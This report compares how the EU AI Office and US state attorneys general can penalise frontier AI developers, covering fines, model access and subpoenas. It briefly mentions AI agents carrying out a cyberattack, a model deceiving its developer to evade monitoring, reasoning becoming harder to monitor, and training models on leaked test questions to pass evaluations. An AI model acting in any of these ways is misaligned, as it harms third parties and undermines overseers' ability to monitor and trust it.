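# Penalties and enforcement capacity for frontier AI: the EU AI Office and US state attorneys general

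## The regulators and the laws they enforce

Two kinds of public authority can penalise companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models. In the European Union, the European Commission can do so through its AI Office. In the United States, state attorneys general can do so in states with a frontier AI law, which so far are California, New York and Illinois. Both sets of rules require large developers to assess the gravest dangers of their models, document their safety practices and report serious incidents. The rules differ in how large a penalty can be and who decides on it. Whether a penalty deters anyone also depends on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, evidence and political will a regulator needs to bring and win a case.

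### The AI Office

The Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 of the Act's current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any mention of the Office elsewhere in the Act is legally a mention of the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and instructs it to entrust the work to the Office.

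The Office does the supervising, but the Commission adopts the fine. Summaries of the Act, including the OECD's, often describe the Office as the body that imposes fines. The distinction matters because the Commission, which would fine an American AI company, also negotiates with the American government over trade. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the Office has sufficient powers and resources, and to report a year later on whether the EU needs a dedicated agency instead.

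The Office is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units. One deals with AI safety and one with regulation and compliance. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good".

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Most states elect theirs, including all three states with frontier AI laws, so an attorney general answers to voters and need not share the governor's priorities. The office long predates AI, and besides any cases against AI developers, it pursues fraud, privacy breaches and misleading advertisements.

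Much of that work relies on general consumer-protection law. In California, for example, a business that breaks the False Advertising Law owes up to $2,500 for each violation, and the attorney general or a local government lawyer can bring the case (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*). In New York, the attorney general can sue to stop unlawful business practices and to recover the money that customers lost through them. A New York State Senate bill restates this power in wider terms. These statutes do not mention frontier models, but they can apply to the companies that make them. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a client memorandum on California's frontier law by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025), warns that what a developer publishes about its safety practices may also fall under the False Advertising Law.

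### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI products and, separately, the models underneath them. Its rules on models cover every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Providers have extra duties if their models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers, such as harm to public security, from the most capable general-purpose models.

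Providers must keep technical documentation ready for the regulator, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from intruders.

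These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, explains that the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its most important change was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out. Headlines about a delayed AI Act refer to this postponement, which did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

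The Act's duties are general, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The AI Office organised the drafting with developers, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties, while other providers must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. The Future of Life Institute notes that signing does not create a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator assumes that a company complies until it finds otherwise. Only a formal European standard has that effect under the Act. Signatories do get lighter scrutiny, since the Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether they keep to the code. It must also take their commitments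 into account when it sets a fine.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident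 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer faces civil penalties under SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53 but face no civil penalty under that section for neglecting them. Kumayama and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

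New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too covers frontier developers but applies most duties, and all the penalties the attorney general can seek, only to large ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes how a "chapter amendment", a bill that revises a law the governor has already signed, brought the final version closer to California's. Some differences remain. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, and large ones must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models used internally. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write detailed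 rules and must consider passing what it receives to the attorney general. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of administering the law.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The act applies from 1 January 2027 to the same group of companies, again with the heaviest duties on those above $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law based on a common template. The main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's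 *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, adds that the developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general within 30 days. The attorney general should therefore receive an outside expert's findings each year without having to request them.

The table gives the highest penalty under each law. The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 101* and New York's from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026).

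| Law | Enforcer | Statutory maximum | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
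| New York RAISE Act, disclosure statements only | Office in the Department of Financial Services, after a hearing | $1,000 per day, plus any unpaid share of costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027. Audits: 1 January 2028 |

### Who decides on a penalty

The Commission investigates a company, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine without going to court. It says it prefers to start with talks with the provider, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If talks fail, it can send a formal request for information, evaluate the model itself, or require the provider to make changes or withdraw the model from the market. Others can prompt it to act. A company that builds on a model can complain, a national regulator can ask the Commission to use its powers, and a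 panel of independent scientists can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It then adopts a decision imposing an administrative fine, which the company owes even though no judge has approved it. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, meaning that the judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one.

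To obtain a civil penalty under the three state laws, an attorney general must file a lawsuit and persuade a court that the company broke the law. The attorney general can investigate and use an investigative subpoena to compel a company to produce documents. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the statutory maximum, and on how many violations the court counts. Many companies would probably settle before judgment, though the prospect of a trial would affect the negotiations. New York's daily penalty for missing or false disclosure statements is an exception, since the state office can impose it after notice and a hearing.

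In the EU, a company that objects to a fine must go to court to challenge it, whereas in the states the regulator must go to court to obtain a penalty. In theory this lets the Commission act faster, but a fine that judges later reduce or annul does little to deter violations. Only the Commission can enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the California and Illinois laws. The New York statute also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Under either system, if the responsible office lacks the staff or the will to act, the penalties in the table will not be imposed.

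Observers draw three different conclusions from these arrangements:

- The EU deters more, because its fines grow with a company's turnover and the Commission can inspect a model or order it off the market.
- The states are the more credible enforcers, because their attorneys general have subpoenas, courts and broad consumer laws that they already know how to use.
- Neither deters yet, because the likely penalties are small beside what frontier developers earn and spend, and the regulators have still to show that they can make them stick.

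## The case for the AI Office: fines tied to turnover and access to the models

Christoph (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Office's new authority "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI". He argues mainly that the Commission can examine a model directly and, in the extreme case, tell the provider to withdraw it, and that it can fine the provider a share of worldwide turnover without leaving the matter to 27 national regulators. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the Office has too few staff for the task and that its first months of enforcement will determine how seriously providers take it, and he does not claim that it will use its powers well. The legal texts mostly support his account of the powers themselves, although he gets one figure wrong and the powers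 have some gaps.

### Documents and information

The powers escalate, starting with requests for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission), the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must already keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission can punish a provider for refusing a request without first proving that anything is wrong with the model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August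 2026.

The Office also receives information it has not requested. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a provider must notify the Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. The Office should therefore hear of the most capable models before they go on sale. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has also set up a complaints tool for the public and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

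How much a provider must hand over depends partly on whether it has signed the Code of Practice. The Commission adopted guidelines for model providers on 18 July 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Christoph writes that, under these guidelines, providers that have not signed can expect more requests and will need to answer in more detail.

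The Office has promised lighter scrutiny to companies that sign the code of practice, and most of the relevant providers have signed. But the Commission keeps its powers to act if the Office finds a problem, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms in its recitals that codes of practice have only "limited legal effect". Christoph sees the unequal treatment as useful pressure on Meta, the best-known company that has not signed, which must either join the code or accept heavier scrutiny. He also suggests that the Office routinely ask all signatories to show how they keep their commitments. Without such checks, the Office might learn of a broken commitment only after something had gone wrong.

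### Access to the model

Documents contain only what the provider chose to write down. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do this to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In a systemic-risk investigation, it does not have to show that the provider's documents fell short. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and may demand access through an API (the interface through which software sends queries to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

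The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission may ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model and for the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it, and may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. With those logs, a provider could read the test questions and train later versions of the model to pass them.

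The same regulation restricts who can do the testing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it doubts the expert's independence or competence. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. The independence rules could reduce the number further, since many qualified evaluators have presumably worked for a developer.

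Model access is probably the Office's clearest advantage over the states. An attorney general can subpoena documents, but the state laws rely mainly on what developers publish and report. From 2028, the Illinois law will also rely on an auditor whom the developer hires.

Even with access to a model, the Office needs a standard to measure it against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it has to enforce against. The Code of Practice names the stages of development at which providers must disclose information, but it largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Some parts of the code require providers to justify their choices, such as the criteria by which they accept a given level of risk, but providers still have discretion over how much to justify.

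Her examples come from public documents. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused dangerous requests, so it was unclear whether it could have carried them out. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's dangerous abilities rather than miss one. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, but OpenAI presented it like a purely technical matter, and nothing required it to do otherwise. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, treating its alignment, roughly its disposition to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. More evaluators would not have settled whether that was acceptable, because they would still have been grading against the provider's own standards.

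Martino Lena wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where providers cannot avoid such judgments. Providers would have to record their decisions against this list, so that the Office could compare companies and challenge those whose decisions stand out. Some of this may be possible already, since Article 91 lets the Office request any information necessary to assess compliance, including why a provider chose a certain threshold. A poor answer would not be a violation unless the Office could identify a duty that the provider had failed to meet. The objection therefore weakens cases about whether a model is safe enough much more than cases about missing documents or refused access.

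### Corrective measures and binding commitments

If the Office does find a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure, with different conditions:

- The provider may have to comply with its general duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as those on documentation and copyright.
- It may have to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.
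- It may have to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article attaches no condition to this beyond the general one that a measure must be necessary and appropriate.

Under Article 93, the Commission can only request these measures. It cannot switch off a model itself, but a provider that ignores a request faces a fine. Losing the European market would presumably cost most companies more than the fine, so the possibility of a withdrawal request may do more than Article 101 to persuade a provider to negotiate. The Commission would also have to defend a withdrawal request as proportionate, given its effects on others, including European businesses that depend on the model.

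Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that points to a violation at first sight, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. Acting quickly could matter a great deal with a dangerous model, because an ordinary investigation might last longer than the model is on sale. But the power is open to legal challenge. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission made the regulation under provisions that allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider could argue that an order to stop selling a model goes beyond such arrangements.

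A case can also end by agreement. Before it requests measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the rules. He thinks it could get results without years of litigation, but warns that accepting vague promises would show providers that the Office is reluctant to confront them. If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case under the implementing regulation. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably still have to prove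 the underlying violation.

### When the Commission can impose a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
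- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The requirement to show intent or negligence makes fines harder to impose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million data-protection fine on Amazon, partly because the regulator had not assessed intent or negligence, even though the court agreed that Amazon had broken the rules. Negligence should be fairly easy to show if a provider misses a deadline after a written warning, but harder if it tested a model carefully by its own criteria and turned out to be wrong.

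The transition period for models that predate August 2025 narrows the first ground for now. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission will have full enforcement powers over those models from August 2027, when their providers must comply. The delay matters less for frontier models because developers replace them quickly. The models that Martino Lena discusses, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, were recent releases when she wrote in November 2026. But many people may keep using an older model, especially if anyone can download it. A provider might also argue that an updated release is still the old model, which would give it another year.

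Christoph reports a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or deny access. But in the European Commission's official text of Article 101, the maximum of 3 percent or €15 million applies to all four grounds. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to other operators, such as companies that sell or use AI systems, that give false information to the authorities. The confusion may arise because summaries often list all the tiers together, as Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) does. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives a maximum that is too high, 7 percent or €35 million, for model providers that breach their duties. Article 99 sets that tier for prohibited AI practices.

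The correction helps Christoph's case, because the actual text sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for the violation the refusal might conceal. With a lower tier for obstruction, a provider with something serious to hide could save money by refusing access and paying the smaller fine.

The Commission has wide discretion over the size of a fine. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no minimum and no formula. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made in a dialogue or a code of practice. It could in principle impose a fine near the ceiling, but a first offence by a cooperative signatory would probably lead to a much smaller one.

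After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file if they agree not to share it. These safeguards will slow the Commission down, but they should help its decisions survive review by the Court of Justice.

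A provider cannot expect to escape a fine by dragging out an investigation for a year or two. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Every request for information, request for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses during court proceedings.

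### Daily penalties and the Digital Omnibus

Regulators often use periodic penalty payments to make companies cooperate. A company that refuses to hand over documents, for example, owes a further sum for each day it refuses. The AI Office has this power over AI systems but apparently not over models.

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged but added strong new powers elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. A typical example is a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. The Office is also solely responsible for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it can inspect sites in the EU, seal premises, recover its costs from companies that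 break the rules, and impose fines under Article 99. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. At the maximum rate, a company that failed to comply for about seven months would owe as much as the highest percentage fine on a model provider.

The Commission appears to lack the power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The words "periodic penalty payment" appear in Article 101, in the sentence on how to set the amount, and in the implementing regulation's rules on time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose one on a model provider. It can treat a long refusal as an aggravating factor when it sets a fine, and it could perhaps send a new request and punish a second refusal, but both are slower than a daily charge.

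The Office's powers over products might indirectly help it enforce the rules on models. It may use what it finds in a product investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the rules on models. An inspection concerning a chatbot could therefore turn up evidence about the model underneath, although inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and the developer may do its research elsewhere. The Office could not use its product powers solely to enforce the duties on systemic risk, since those duties concern the model. Somewhat oddly, a developer can face a daily charge for stonewalling the Office about a chatbot but not about the much more consequential model.

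### Whose turnover counts, and in which year

Article 101 of the Act limits fines on providers to 3 percent of "their annual total worldwide turnover". The size of this cap depends on whose turnover counts, which the Act does not settle. It could be the turnover of the company that places the model on the market or that of the whole corporate group it belongs to.

If a subsidiary with €2 billion in turnover develops a model and its parent group has €200 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €6 billion if the group's does. When turnover is below €500 million, 3 percent of it is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead. A research subsidiary that supplies its sister companies and sells little to outsiders might face that maximum if only its own turnover counts. For a developer that does not belong to a larger group, both readings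 give the same result.

The wording favours the narrow reading. Article 99 bases its percentages on the turnover of the offender "if the offender is an undertaking", as *Global AI Governance Overview* quotes it. In EU law an undertaking is an economic unit and can include a parent company and its subsidiaries, so regulators in competition and data-protection cases calculate the maximum fine from group turnover. The word "undertaking" does not appear in Article 101. In the 2026 Digital Omnibus, lawmakers also distinguished between a model and a system from "the same provider" and those from different providers within the same undertaking. A provider's lawyers would argue that the legislature knew how to refer to a group and chose not to, and that courts should not widen a penalty by interpretation.

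The purpose of the article suggests that fines should be based on the whole group's turnover. A fine must be dissuasive, and €15 million would hardly dissuade a parent company that earns that much in an hour or two. The narrow reading would also reward groups for placing their models in a subsidiary with low sales. The EU has long looked at the whole economic unit, which might persuade the Court of Justice to read Article 101 in the same way. Christoph appears to assume this reading, since he illustrates the fines with the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The position is reasonable but uncertain, so until the Court rules, the largest figures in circulation for companies that belong to groups are best treated as an upper bound.

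The cap is also based on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which understates the size of a fast-growing company. If turnover doubles, a fine of 3 percent of last year's turnover is 1.5 percent of this year's. Article 101 does not specify what the year must precede. In EU competition law it is normally the year before the decision, and if the same applies here, a slow investigation raises the maximum fine for a growing company. If a violation in 2026 led to a decision in 2029, the cap would be based on 2028 turnover, which might be many times the company's turnover in 2026 but still less than its turnover in 2029.

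### One enforcer for the whole EU

Christoph's other main argument concerns who imposes the fine. The Commission alone enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, so a provider cannot choose its regulator by choosing where in the EU to put its office. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, national authorities enforce the rules, and the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads in cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have that base in Ireland. By January 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4.04 billion of the roughly €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Critics have long complained that some national authorities lack resources and apply the law inconsistently.

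Central enforcement should bring faster and more consistent decisions, and it lets the EU gather its scarce technical experts in one place instead of spreading them over 27 authorities. But if the Commission decides not to fine a model provider, no national regulator can do so instead. Under the GDPR, when one authority is slow, another can at least press it to act or take urgent measures in its own territory.

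Centralisation also doesn't cover everything that happens to a model after release. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the AI Office still has to coordinate with national authorities, for instance when it takes coercive measures on a member state's territory. If a hospital or bank uses a product that another company has built on a frontier model, a national authority will usually supervise that product. Many of these authorities are not ready. According to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their single contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was August 2025.

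## The case for the state attorneys general: subpoenas, courts and general consumer law

State attorneys general can act against AI developers such as OpenAI or Google without new authority, using the same statutes and courts they have long used to sue drug makers, banks and technology companies. Three of the lawyers named on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI also worked on the appeal in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a surgical-implant case that ended in penalties of about $302 million. The argument that the states are the more credible enforcers rests on that experience, and on most leading developers being American companies that American courts can easily reach. It is most persuasive when a developer has misled people about a danger, and less so when the developer has been honest and the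 dispute is over whether a model is safe enough.

### Reach over the developers

The OpenAI companies are Delaware entities with their main offices in San Francisco, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters in California. California's attorney general can therefore sue all four in their home state, where they have no serious objection to the court's jurisdiction. Their staff, records and bank accounts are also nearby, whereas the Commission has to supervise the companies from another continent.

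Other states need some link to the company. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's "long-arm" statute, which gives its courts power over outsiders who do business there, and points to ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida. Almost any state could make the same argument about a popular chatbot. Florida has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, alleging that he directed the conduct. The Commission, by contrast, can fine only the provider under Article 101.

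A developer can keep a model out of Europe for a while, as Meta has done with some of its Llama models. Withdrawing from California, New York and Illinois while selling to the rest of the country would be much harder. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' frontier AI laws as a de facto national standard.

This advantage largely disappears with foreign developers. A Chinese company that releases its model weights for anyone to download may have no American office, staff or revenue. An attorney general might win a judgment against it but would struggle to collect, and the Commission would face a similar problem.

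### Investigative subpoenas

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not grant subpoena power, so attorneys general rely on older laws. In California, sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's remit and subpoena witnesses and records. The attorney general has this power as head of the Department of Justice. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business.

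An attorney general can issue a subpoena without showing that a violation is likely. California courts will generally enforce one if the inquiry falls within the office's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. But if a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a judge to order compliance, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it defies that order. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Commission has more power over a company that stalls, because it can fine a provider for a similar refusal without first going to court.

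Once the state has filed a lawsuit, it can also use discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence. The state's lawyers can question executives under oath and demand internal documents, and the judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence. Discovery is powerful but slow. In the Johnson & Johnson case, a judge ordered the parties in April 2018 to agree which versions of the company's marketing documents to treat as final. They signed the list in June 2019, a month before the trial.

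SB 53 should help the attorney general know what to ask for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees don't get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still covers them.

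### The penalty clause in SB 53

Under section 22757.15, only the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own safety framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

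Unlike the EU's Article 101, California's law does not require intent or negligence for these penalties. The closest it comes is an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that misses a reporting deadline through confusion has still broken the law, though a court would presumably treat the violation as minor.

The penalty for breaching a framework has the broadest reach. A framework must cover, among other things, the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the measures the developer will take if a model has them, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that crosses a certain threshold and then releases it, the attorney general can sue even if the company published every required document on time.

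However, the developer writes the promises, so it can word them vaguely. It can also change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies may respond to the penalty by promising less. The attorney general could still argue that a framework too vague to describe the company's approach is not a "compliant document", but a court might be reluctant to decide how much detail is enough.

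The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and injured no one might not meet any of these definitions. California's suit against OpenAI concerns a cyberattack by the company's agents, and its first page cites only general statutes: the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

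### New York's smaller penalties, and Illinois

New York legislators passed a much harsher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. PYMNTS reported that it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage.

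Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The negotiators cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some sources still give the older figures, including Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), which lists the $10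 million maximum that the amendments repealed.

The loss of the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases probably matters more than the tenfold cut in penalties, which attracted attention. The ban would have let an attorney general argue that a model was too dangerous to release, whatever its developer had written about it. Neither the final law nor SB 53 has such a rule.

The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek penalties for the same four failures as in California. It does not define when a violation counts as "subsequent". Suppose a developer fails to file ten reports and the attorney general sues over all of them at once. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier judgment, the maximum penalty is $10 million. If the first missing report counts as the first violation and the other nine as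 subsequent, the maximum is $28 million.

New York's wording is slightly stricter in one respect. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The New York wording should make a vague framework easier to challenge.

The Department of Financial Services has a larger role than any comparable body in California. Its rulemaking authority is broader than its enforcement authority, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as broad. The department's new AI office can require further reports, such as information about what happened after an incident. If a developer ignored such a requirement, the attorney general could probably seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties, because the penalty clause applies to any document required under the Act. The office's own daily penalty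 for missing or false disclosure statements comes to only $365,000 a year, and the office must persuade the attorney general to sue for anything larger.

Illinois copied New York's penalty amounts, but its duties concerning safety frameworks start only on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Until then, the Illinois attorney general cannot seek penalties when a company breaches its framework. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. Their support makes them less likely to challenge the law in court, although it may also mean that they do not expect it to cost them much.

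### General consumer law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave the remedies in existing law available. An attorney general can add claims under older statutes to a case brought under these two laws, or bring those claims alone. The older statutes apply regardless of a company's revenue and require no link to catastrophic risk.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) explains that each of the three words is a separate ground for liability:

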